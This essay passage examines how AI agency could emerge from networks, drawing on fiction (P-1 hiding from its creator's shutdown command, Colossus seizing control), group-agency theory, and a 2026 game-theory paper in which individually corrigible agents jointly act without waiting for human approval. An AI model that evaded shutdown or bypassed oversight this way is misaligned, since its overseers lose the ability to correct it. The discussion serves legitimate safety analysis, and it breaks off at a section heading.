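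Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", first published in the 1960s, has a much purer case of an agent that nobody designed. Soon after satellites link the world's telephone exchanges into one system, every telephone on Earth rings at once. An engineer discussing the event with colleagues over lunch suggests that exchange switches resemble neurons, that the linked network now has more switches than a brain has neurons, and that the ringing was like a newborn baby's first cry. Faults then spread to other systems that depend on the network. By the time the engineers think of shutting down the satellites, it is too late. The network's builders meant it to carry telephone calls and did not intend to create a mind or give the network a goal.

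In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities who run a lunar colony keep adding memory and processors to their main computer and put it in charge of other machines. By its third year, it has one and a half times as many components as a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. The narrator Mannie, a computer technician who names it Mike, declines to argue about whether a machine can be self-aware. Mike wants company and better jokes. He gets some of his goals from the people he talks to, and joins a revolution largely because his new friends are planning one.

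Heinlein also complicates his own explanation. Near the end of the novel, bombs cut many of Mike's connections. Technicians repair the damage and the computer works, but Mike never speaks again. Mannie wonders whether the loss took Mike below some critical size, or whether the shock killed him, and never finds out. If the number of components were all that mattered, the repairs should have brought Mike back.

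### Programs that outgrow their instructions

In other stories of the period, a machine takes its instructions further than anyone expected. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), Charles Forbin seals an American computer he designed inside a mountain, with control of the country's nuclear missiles and orders to prevent war. It soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link. The two machines develop a shared language, and when the governments cut the connection, they launch missiles to force its return. Together they then take charge of humanity to keep the peace. The link makes this possible, but the machines are pursuing the goal that Forbin was told to build in. Nobody planned for them to decide that human freedom gets in the way of that goal.

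In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student named Gregory Burgess writes P-1, a program that follows telephone links to break into other computers, copies itself onto each one and learns from failed attempts. He later adds routines that help it avoid detection. When it succeeds, he sends a command to shut it down and assumes it is gone because it stops answering. Three years later it contacts him, having taken over about 20,000 mainframe computers. P-1 explains that looking for resources and avoiding detection were close enough to hunger and fear to start its development, and that it became self-aware once it had enough storage.

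This is the most detailed account of a goal's origin in any of these stories, and it doesn't depend on awareness. A program that seeks more machines and hides from operators is already protecting itself in a limited way. When P-1 later tries to move into a secure government computer that can run for long periods without outside help, it is still pursuing the goals Burgess wrote, with more foresight. Its agency was designed at first and grew through learning. Burgess's shutdown command failed because he had written a program that evades people who want to stop it.

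The machine mind in Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) has a similar origin, which is revealed only at the end. A figure called the Mailman is recruiting hackers and apparently bringing down governments. It replies only in text and after long delays, so the hackers who investigate it suspect that it is an alien. The Mailman turns out to be a program from a National Security Agency research project to protect government systems, which someone left running by mistake and which slowly grew. The delays concealed that it couldn't imitate a human mind in real time. Nobody intended its bid for power, but the project had given it a purpose and a reason to watch over networks. In a 1993 essay, Vinge presented the idea of a network waking up as a serious forecast.

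In more recent stories, AIs develop from newer technology. Gizmodo mentions Charles Stross's novel *Rule 34*, in which an AI develops from the decision-making needed to run a sophisticated spam filter, and the television series *Person of Interest*, in which one develops from a surveillance system. Both systems are first built to predict what people will do. They resemble P-1 more than Clarke's telephones because each had a purpose from the start.

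The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Work | What the makers designed | What they did not design | What set off the change | Where the goal came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* | Control of a defence network | A new kind of intelligence | The network "got smart" | Possibly the defence mission, applied to everyone |
| *Terminator 2* | Control of strategic weapons | Self-awareness and the will to survive | Rapid learning, then an attempted shutdown | Unexplained |
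| *Terminator 3* | Defence software | Its spread and its revolt | An order to remove a virus that was Skynet itself | Unexplained, but carried by one program |
| Gibson, *Neuromancer* | Two AIs and one AI's drive to unite | The interests of the merged mind | People break the locks and supply a code word | Marie-France for the union; the merger for what follows |
| "Answer" | One machine to answer every question | Its power and its defence of the switch | The last connection | Unexplained |
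| "Dial F for Frankenstein" | A telephone network | Any mind or goal | Satellites link the exchanges | The connections themselves |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | A computer that runs a colony | Awareness and a wish for company | Added hardware | Waking, then friendship |
| *Colossus* | Control of missiles and orders to prevent war | Rule over humanity | The discovery of Guardian | The orders |
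| *The Adolescence of P-1* | A program that spreads, learns and hides | Self-awareness and long-term plans | Enough captured computers | The original instructions |
| *True Names* | A program to protect government systems | Its growth and bid for power | Someone left it running | Probably the protective task |

Clarke's story is the only one in which the makers gave the whole system no goal and its parts had none of their own. It also contains the least explanation of how a goal could arise. The engineers compare the network with the brain to explain why it might be conscious, and the rest of the story takes for granted that a conscious network would want things.

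### Assumptions the stories share

That jump from awareness to wanting is one of four assumptions that recur in these stories. Another is that enough connections will produce a mind. Clarke and Heinlein both count components and compare the total with a brain. This second assumption is mainly about consciousness, and it is weak because a brain's neurons have a particular arrangement that a telephone network lacks. For agency, the number of connections matters less than what they carry. Ten thousand more programs that only received copies of the kettle shop's forecast would add nothing to the shop's loop. Whether real networks could develop goals this way, without anyone building them in, is a separate question that needs better evidence than a count of components.

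The stories also tend to have the machine wake at a single moment. Skynet wakes at 2:14 a.m., and Brown's machine wakes after one drop of solder. This idea fits consciousness better than agency, if it fits either. Perhaps there is a first instant at which it is like something to be a given system, though nobody knows how to detect it. Agency comes in degrees, so a system may become a little more goal-directed each month without there being a moment when it becomes an agent. *True Names* is closer to this, since the Mailman grows slowly and nobody notices. Behaviour can still change abruptly, because adding one connection may close a loop. Even then, the kettle shop would give no signal that it had started to promote kettles, and the change might take weeks to appear in its sales records.

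The result is also usually one mind. Brown's billions of computers speak with one voice, and Colossus and Guardian soon act together. The number of agents in a system is a question about agency because it depends on which boundary gives the best predictions. Some of the stories treat this question more carefully. Gibson's merged mind falls apart, and in the comic *The Terminator: Tempest* the human resistance destroys Skynet's master control, expecting the rest of its network to collapse. The separate machine complexes keep fighting because they don't need a leader, but without one, nobody can surrender for them. A group without a centre can pursue a goal effectively and have nobody an opponent could negotiate with.

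Survival is a goal, so the wish to survive belongs to the subject of agency, while awareness belongs to consciousness. The stories treat awareness as the cause of the wish to survive, but either can exist without the other. Kenton and colleagues noted that many different goals give a system a reason to preserve itself, and an unconscious system could act on such a reason. P-1 was already hiding before it became self-aware. Conversely, in Gibson's *Neuromancer*, Wintermute works toward a merger that will end its separate existence, and the Flatline, which says that it feels sentient, asks Case to erase it.

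An engineer who relied on these assumptions would look for the wrong signs: whether the system was large enough, had shown signs of self-awareness or objected to being switched off. A group of fairly small programs could fail all three tests and still keep restoring a behaviour whenever someone blocked it.

### How such stories shape opinion

Researchers have studied AI stories mainly as an influence on public opinion. In 2018 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which drew on workshops held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The report found that popular English-language stories focus on human-like machines and on extreme hopes or fears. It warned that this focus could misdirect public debate, and with it research funding and regulation. It could also leave less attention for systems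 that do not resemble people, such as networks of trading or pricing programs.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on that project, then surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) pairs each common hope with a fear. The pair closest to Skynet is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others and the fear that it will rise up against its owners. They argue that control links the two, because an AI strong enough to dominate an enemy may be too strong for its owner to control. This fits *Colossus* and all three versions of Skynet, in which a military gives an AI control of its weapons to gain an advantage.

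With Kate Coughlan, they asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK about eight such hopes and fears. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports that 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots. Most of the eight scenarios caused more concern than excitement, including some that the researchers had framed as hopes. The survey shows which ideas people hold, but it can't show that those ideas came from films, since news coverage and advertising use the same images.

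*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), an American survey by Karim Nader and colleagues, came nearer to testing the connection. It found that people who thought films and television portrayed AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot, and less likely to think of lost jobs or surveillance. This is still a correlation, and someone who already fears an uprising may find *The Terminator* more realistic for that reason.

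The political scientist Isabella Hermann puts some of the blame on how people use the stories. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction: between narratives and metaphors*, she argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not a forecast. A plot needs characters, so writers make machines autonomous and human-like regardless of what the technology can do. This would explain why Skynet becomes self-aware on a particular date and has an enemy. Hermann considers the real dangers to be surveillance, discrimination and manipulation by governments and companies that use AI. Her explanation of the stories doesn't depend on that list, which looks incomplete after a swarm of AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

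Some journalism also mistakes surprising behaviour for a sign of a hidden mind. Gizmodo recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading caused a sudden fall in share prices, and imagines superintelligence arising from the same systems. It asks what hope there is of understanding "the sentience behind it" when nobody quite understands the crash itself. But the crash did not require sentience. Unexpected behaviour is good evidence that designers misjudged how the parts would interact, and much weaker evidence that the whole was trying to do anything.

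Familiar stories can also make it harder to raise a reasonable concern. Adom Online's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* describes a scene from the sitcom *Silicon Valley* in which an entrepreneur assures a focus group that his software will not turn into Skynet, and loses the group's support by saying so. The article concludes that *The Terminator* "helps and hinders" our understanding of AI.

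Fiction may help, and the best evidence that it does comes from particular incidents. *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes how President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in 1983, a film in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his senior general whether anyone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security. The film's premise that outsiders could reach military systems through a telephone line was sound, although its computer was as fanciful as Skynet.

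Fiction has also given engineers ideas. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) features a "tapeworm", a program that lives in a network and survives the loss of any one segment. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox, borrowed the name for their experimental "worm" programs, which spread useful work across idle computers. Their 1982 paper describes how they left a small worm running overnight and returned to find crashed machines throughout the building. The worm had no goal of its own, and nobody thought it had become conscious. The novel had given them a fair picture of why a distributed program is hard to stop, which is also the most realistic part of Skynet in *Terminator 3*.

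Vinge's *True Names* had a similar following among hackers and computer scientists, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote an afterword for it. He used the afterword to set out his theory that a human mind is a collection of perhaps a hundred different kinds of computer, which specialise in different tasks and communicate only crudely. He suggested that the conscious part is like an executive who picks items from a menu without knowing how the other parts carry them out. If Minsky was right, every human mind is a group of connected subsystems acting as one agent.

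## When a group of parts counts as one agent

An agent's judgements and preferences have to fit together well enough for an observer to predict what it will do from what it wants. A group can fail this requirement even if every member meets it, so connecting many specialised parts, as Minsky thought the brain does, doesn't guarantee that they will act as one agent.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

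Suppose the owner of the kettle shop replaces the ordering program with three buying agents that vote. The shop should stock a new kettle only if the kettle is safe (P) and will make a profit (Q). Each agent votes on P, on Q and on "P and Q", and the majority decides each question.

| | P: it is safe | Q: it will make a profit | P and Q: stock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
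| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group contradicts itself even though none of its agents does. By votes of two to one, it holds that the kettle is safe, that the kettle will make a profit, and that the kettle is not both safe and profitable. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this "discursive dilemma" at length in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Nobody can predict from the group's beliefs whether it will stock the kettle, because the decision depends on which questions someone puts to the vote.

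Preferences can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the three agents also choose what to put on the front page. Agent A ranks the kettle first, then the toaster, then the lamp. Agent B's order is toaster, lamp, kettle, and Agent C's is lamp, kettle, toaster. A majority prefers the kettle to the toaster (A and C), the toaster to the lamp (A and B), and the lamp to the kettle (B and C), so the majority's preferences run in a circle.

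No utility function can describe such a group. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that follows it picks the available outcome with the highest number. Here the kettle's number would have to be higher than the toaster's, the toaster's higher than the lamp's, and the lamp's higher than the kettle's. If the shop compares two products and then compares the winner with the third, the product that enters last wins. An observer could therefore predict the front page perfectly from the order of the votes, but could not predict it by asking what the group wants. The engineer Eric Drexler concludes more generally that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents.

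### How groups become consistent

A group can avoid the discursive dilemma if it stops letting the majority settle every question separately. It could vote only on P and on Q and deduce the rest, which would lead it to stock the kettle. It could vote only on the combined claim "P and Q", which would lead it to reject the kettle with no official view about why. Or it could take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers settle any later ones they imply. Its answers would then always be consistent, but they could depend on the order. If the agents voted on P and then on "P and Q", they would have to conclude that the kettle won't make a profit, although most of them think it will.

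List and Pettit proved that, for questions linked like these, any procedure that treats all members equally and decides each question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question, will give incomplete or inconsistent answers for some combinations of views, even when each member's own views are consistent.

Preference cycles also have partial remedies. If the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, as might happen in a vote on the kettle's price, no cycle can arise. The favourite of the member in the middle of that line then beats every alternative. Another remedy is to award points for first and second place, but at the kettle shop all three products would tie.

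A group that votes on reasons can make a decision that all its members oppose. This happens if there is a third requirement, that the supplier can deliver on time, and Agent A doubts only the safety, Agent B only the profit and Agent C only the supplier. All three agents then oppose stocking the kettle, but each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the group deduces that it should stock the kettle, and does. One decision isn't a goal, but a group that regularly decided like this would be hard to predict from its members' conclusions. List and Pettit hold that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even if its members don't share its beliefs or desires.

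List (2021) applies this idea to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that companies and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents, so they raise similar questions about who is responsible for what they do. He treats consciousness only as a possible ground for giving AI a stronger moral status, which he considers very hypothetical for now. Because treating AI systems as agents can leave no person clearly responsible, List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it capable of moral behaviour or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous with current technology and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality.

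The parallel with companies is weakest for agency that nobody designed. People wrote a company's charter and voting rules, and its officers can sign a liability agreement. A loose network of AI agents may have no agreed way to settle conflicts between its members, so it is more likely to contradict itself. There may also be nobody with the authority to accept liability for it.

### A test based on prediction

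An observer can ask of any group, chartered or not, whether treating it as one agent helps predict what it does. This applies Dennett's intentional stance to a group, and it faces the earlier objection that every system, even a rock, fits some goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which an observer can describe as having exactly that goal. They also cite a classic result about inferring goals from behaviour, that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does.

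*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the intentional stance into a mathematical test that partly meets this objection. Its models separate each quantity from the mechanism that produces it. At the kettle shop, today's price is a quantity, and the pricing program's rule for setting it is a mechanism. An experimenter can change either one. For a part that makes decisions, the mechanism is its policy.

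A part is an agent, relative to a utility function, if its policy is a rational response to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. In the main version of the theory, "rational" means no other policy would give higher expected utility if everything else stayed the same. The part must therefore respond well to changes that have not happened yet, such as customers reacting differently to discounts.

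A utility function that gives every outcome the same number is still a problem, because it makes every policy equally good, so everything counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that describing a system this way produces no false predictions, but no useful ones either. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the broken thermostat, but not a thermostat that changes its rule in some pointless way whenever someone repairs the boiler, because the constant utility function fits that behaviour too. Calling a system an agent is informative only if the claim includes a goal that rules out some behaviour.

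Now take a group. We have a detailed model of all its parts and a simple model in which one agent stands for several of them. To compare the two, we need one translation for outcomes, written τ, and another for interventions, written ω. The simple model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *y* that we can translate,

τ(what happens in the detailed model after *y*) = what happens in the simple model after ω(*y*).

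If chance plays a part, the two sides must have the same probabilities. The equation must also hold when nobody intervenes. On this approach, a group is one agent when such a simple model exists and the part that represents the group is an agent. Other measures are possible, such as Christoph Riedl's, which detects information about the future that only the whole group carries. Causal abstraction has the advantage of testing what happens when something changes.

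### The actor and the critic

The main example in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* is a common kind of reinforcement learning program with two parts. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately, so neither part has the objective of maximising the reward itself.

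Suppose the program can take action 0 or action 1, and the world then ends up in state 0 or state 1. Take invented numbers. State 0 brings a reward with probability 0.2 and state 1 with probability 0.9. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts

- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for action 0
- 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 for action 1

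so the actor chooses action 1. If we now swap the rewards, so that state 0 brings one with probability 0.9 and state 1 with probability 0.2, the critic's predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor changes to action 0. A simple model with a single agent that maximises reward predicts the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these probabilities.

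This solves a puzzle about incentives. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that an observer could describe such a program as one agent, but they did not justify this. Examined separately, neither part seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the world. The critic only has to be accurate, and the actor's score depends only on its action. Yet the program as a whole steers toward whichever state gives more reward, which a safety check on each part would miss.

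The two models can disagree if someone tampers with the critic, because the single-agent model leaves it out. If an engineer froze the critic's predictions at 0.41 and 0.76 and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep choosing action 1, and the single-agent model would be wrong. The example also isn't a case of emergent agency, because programmers build actors and critics so that the whole program will seek reward.

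A shared goal isn't enough to make two agents into one. Suppose two programs at the kettle shop must each choose an old or a new message format, and both have the sole goal of maximizing the shop's profit. The profit is 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if the formats don't match. A single agent in charge of both programs would always choose the new format. But if both programs are using the old one, neither has a reason to switch alone, because that would reduce the profit from 1 to 0. They could keep using the old format forever, which the single-agent model would not predict.

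Jørgensen and colleagues show that the problem disappears if each program chooses assuming that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick the new format, and the pair behaves as one agent. Whether a group counts as an agent can therefore depend on how its members expect one another to respond, even if their goals stay the same.

### Countries as agents

Few real groups will match a simple model exactly, so it helps to measure how close they come. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from domestic pollution, up to a point, and was harmed by the world's total. They then reduced citizens' desire for pollution by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how each country's pollution would change.

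The simple model replaced each country's citizens with one agent whose utility function had the same form as theirs. A neural network learned to translate a change in the 1,000 citizens' preferences into a change in the five countries' preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 such changes and tested it on 500 new ones. Their baseline forecast was that pollution would stay at its level from before the change.

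They compared three ways of voting. In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, the country picks the level that is best for them in total, and payments make honest reporting worthwhile. In median voting, the country adopts the middle choice. In the random dictator system, the country picks one citizen at random and does what that citizen wants.

| Voting system | Error of the model with five agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
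|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is close to guaranteed because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form. The simple model can therefore match the detailed one exactly, and the remaining error comes from imperfect training. Median voting is a better test because nothing guarantees a match. It probably works well partly because each citizen has one favourite level of pollution and likes others less the further they are from it, which rules out preference cycles.

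When a randomly drawn dictator decides each vote, a country's preferences are consistent within that vote because they are one person's. But the next draw may give the country different preferences, so no fixed utility function predicts what it will do. To be an agent, a group needs a goal that is both consistent and lasting.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes nothing changes. The experiment doesn't compare the model of countries as agents with a good statistical model without agents, so it can't show that treating countries as agents predicts better than every alternative.

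### Can parts with fixed rules form an agent?

The same theory can sometimes rule out collective agency. Proposition 16 in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* concerns a simple model in which one decision stands for the decisions of a group of parts. It assumes that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the parts. The group is then not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

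- Each part in the group has a policy that never responds to changes in the mechanisms of the rest of the system.
- The simple model preserves every difference between the inputs to the group's decision.

If no part ever changes its policy, the relation between the group's inputs and its actions stays the same. If the translation into the simple model also keeps different inputs distinct, the relation stays the same there too. But a non-trivial agent has to change its policy in at least one case, so the group can't be a non-trivial agent.

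In a hypothetical ant colony with fixed rules, each ant follows a strong scent trail 90% of the time and a faint one 10% of the time, whatever else changes. If the food moves from north to south, new trails form and the ants go south. Their policy stays the same, because they still follow strong and faint trails at the same rates. By Proposition 16, the colony therefore isn't a non-trivial agent.

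The condition about inputs prevents a misleading result. Suppose an observer records only whether there is a trail, not how strong it is. In calm weather, 80% of the trails are strong, so the ants follow trails 74% of the time. Then wind disperses the scent, only 20% of the trails are strong, and the ants follow them 26% of the time. The colony seems to have changed its policy, even though each ant still responds to trails of a given strength as it did before.

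The conclusion about the ants comes almost entirely from the definition of a non-trivial agent, which requires an agent to change its policy. A group whose parts all have fixed policies fails this requirement, but so would a single ant with fixed rules, or a chess program that kept playing ordinary chess after someone changed how bishops move. Proposition 16 shows that combining fixed parts can't supply the flexibility the definition requires, which isn't a weakness specific to groups.

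Someone who thinks the colony is an agent could reply that it abandons an empty food source and finds another, which is the kind of adaptation that matters. On the working definition, this is at least some evidence of agency, since the colony changes its actions when they stop bringing in food. One could also count evolution as part of the system, as Kenton and colleagues counted the thermostat's designers. Over many generations, a change in the environment would change the ants' rules, so the first condition would fail and Proposition 16 would not apply.

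The four programs at the kettle shop have fixed code, so on this stricter definition the shop isn't an agent. That could change if the owner let the programs retrain every night on the latest sales. Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their internal numbers usually stay fixed while they work, but they can read about a change in their circumstances and behave differently. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help check AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides, and which depends on the debaters not working together. But debaters that adjust their strategies to each other don't meet the first condition, so this result would offer little reassurance about them.

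### The choice of frame

The argument about the ants is partly about what counts as a change. Abel and colleagues make the same point about a fixed rule that links each input to an output. The rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. They call the full set of choices behind a judgement of agency a reference frame.

In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole neural network or around only its last few layers. This choice can change the answers to technical questions, including which policy is best for the agent.

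If we draw the boundary around the actor alone, we find an agent whose goal is high predictions, but if we include the critic, we find one whose goal is reward. Both descriptions are correct. We need the first to predict what happens when someone tampers with the critic, while the second is simpler and works for changes in the outside world.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that Dennett's approach could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

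### Agents made of agents

An observer may find it useful to treat a group as one agent even if its members would do better apart. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when all the members benefit from combining. Their theory is meant for tendencies inside a single neural network, but the mathematics applies to any agents that fit its definitions.

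One model represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and treats a high probability as a strong preference. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. To combine several agents, the model multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, with weights as exponents, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This "logarithmic pooling" favours outcomes that no member strongly dislikes. A member benefits if its average utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

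With only two possible outcomes, the members of a group can't all benefit from combining. Suppose one member gives outcome A a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6. Both favour A, and any combination gives it a probability between these numbers, so the second member benefits and the first loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose, because the combination gives each member's favourite a lower probability than that member did.

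With three outcomes, both agents can gain. Suppose one agent's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, and the other's are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are about 0.041, 0.041 and 0.918. Each agent's second choice becomes less likely, but C, which both like best, becomes more likely. Each one's average utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360. The gain is small and depends on their agreeing about C from the start. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups of agents, no choice of weights makes every member better off.

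Simply averaging the probabilities leaves at least one member worse off, however many outcomes there are. In the same example, it gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and each agent's average utility falls to about −0.417. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to a random dictator, where one member is picked at random to decide, because both give the same chances of each outcome. The random dictator therefore has this problem too, in addition to making countries hard to predict in the simulation.

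This theory describes when a combination might be stable, but it does not show that the combination is an agent. Its definition of an agent does not require behaviour to change when the effects of actions change. It also treats predicting an outcome as a way of favouring it, although a weather forecaster can expect rain without wanting it. This treatment is reasonable for a system that acts to make its predictions come true. It also matches how engineers train language models, which score well when they give a high probability to the text that follows.

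### Safe members, unsafe group

Combining agents can also remove corrigibility, which engineers want to keep. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a robot can have a reason to be corrigible when it isn't sure whether people would like the result of its action. Letting them decide can benefit the robot because they may stop it from doing something harmful.

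Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend this to groups. Each agent can act without permission, wait for a human decision or switch itself off. The human knows how good each action would be but sometimes makes mistakes. An agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as the other options. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how unreliable the human is, the agent is corrigible when

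|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

An agent that is very sure its action is good or bad has little reason to ask a human about it. It also has less reason to ask if the human often makes mistakes.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the value of running both is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent on its own waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent's estimate for its own campaign is just inside this range, so each is individually corrigible. The table gives each agent's expected value, with Agent 1's figure first.

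| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If Agent 2 is off, Agent 1 prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. But if Agent 2 is on and waits, Agent 1 prefers to act, because 0.41 is more than 0.39. Agent 2 then does better by acting too, which gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03. The only stable pair of choices is for both to launch their campaigns without asking. Each agent acts because, if it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

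In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler example in which two countries' AI systems detect a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so both waiting and both acting are stable. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if waiting together is stable and no member prefers an option other than waiting in any stable pattern. These two systems fail the second condition because each prefers to act when the other acts.

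Individual corrigibility is enough in one case, when the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. What one agent does then has no effect on whether the other should wait, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents form a corrigible group of any size. But the result is fragile. Suppose an agent with σ and β equal to 1 expects its action to be worth 0.40, and the two agents' actions together are worth an extra 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, which is over the limit, so it stops waiting.

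The model is simplified. It assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and don't learn from each other, and that only one person oversees them. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication could help agents agree to wait but could also let them mislead each other. The advertising example uses agents that are already close to the limit, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be.

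When both agents bypass the manager, each is still acting on its own estimate, so the failure doesn't mean that they have become one agent with a goal of escaping control. Both expect a better result if they both wait than if they both act. An engineer who suspected a shared goal of escape could check by giving each campaign its own full budget, so that the campaigns' values add up. Both agents would then go back to waiting, whereas a group that was trying to escape control would have no reason to stop bypassing the manager.

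## Whether connection alone can produce goals

The two advertising agents that bypassed the manager had goals before anyone connected them. A bolder idea, familiar from Clarke's telephone exchanges and other fictional networks, is that parts without goals could acquire one together just because there were enough of them. The argument has three premises:

- A network can have as many parts and links as a brain.
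- A network that complex will be intelligent.
- An intelligent network will have goals.

The best-known serious version of the idea is in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It lists four ways in which an intelligence greater than ours might appear within thirty years, one of which is that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Vinge adds that if enough everyday devices contained computers by then, all our artefacts might seem to wake at once. Other writers compare the network to a nervous system. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, by the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen, reviews their work and defines the global brain as the intelligent network formed by people and the computers, stores of knowledge and communication links that connect them.

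### Counting the parts

Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine as intelligent as a person before hardware was as powerful as a brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought such hardware was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that if the minority was right, engineers might build very powerful hardware that never became intelligent. He also expected the software to be difficult, and he saw powerful hardware as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient.

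Some writers on the global brain rely much more heavily on size. Heylighen describes an argument by the physicist Peter Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress that a complex system reorganises itself at a higher level once it has about ten billion parts and they communicate fast enough. They took the brain to have ten billion neurons and expected the world to soon have nearly ten billion people, linked by the Internet. Heylighen rejects this as a coarse analogy and points out that the usual estimate for the brain is now nearer 100 billion neurons, which leaves humanity far short.

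The argument fails even with the corrected figure. One of Nvidia's Blackwell processors has 208 billion transistors, roughly twice as many as a brain has neurons, and nobody thinks this makes the chip intelligent. A defender could reasonably reply that a neuron does much more than a transistor, or that links matter more than parts, but anyone who makes either reply gives up the claim that a count can settle the question.

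Even a complete map of a brain's connections would leave out a great deal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the mid-1980s. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that this map was not enough to reproduce the worm's brain, because researchers also needed to know which connections excite a neuron and which inhibit it, how strong each connection is, and how the neurons change over time. A network may well match a brain in size, but that is very little reason to conclude that it will have goals.

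### From complexity to intelligence

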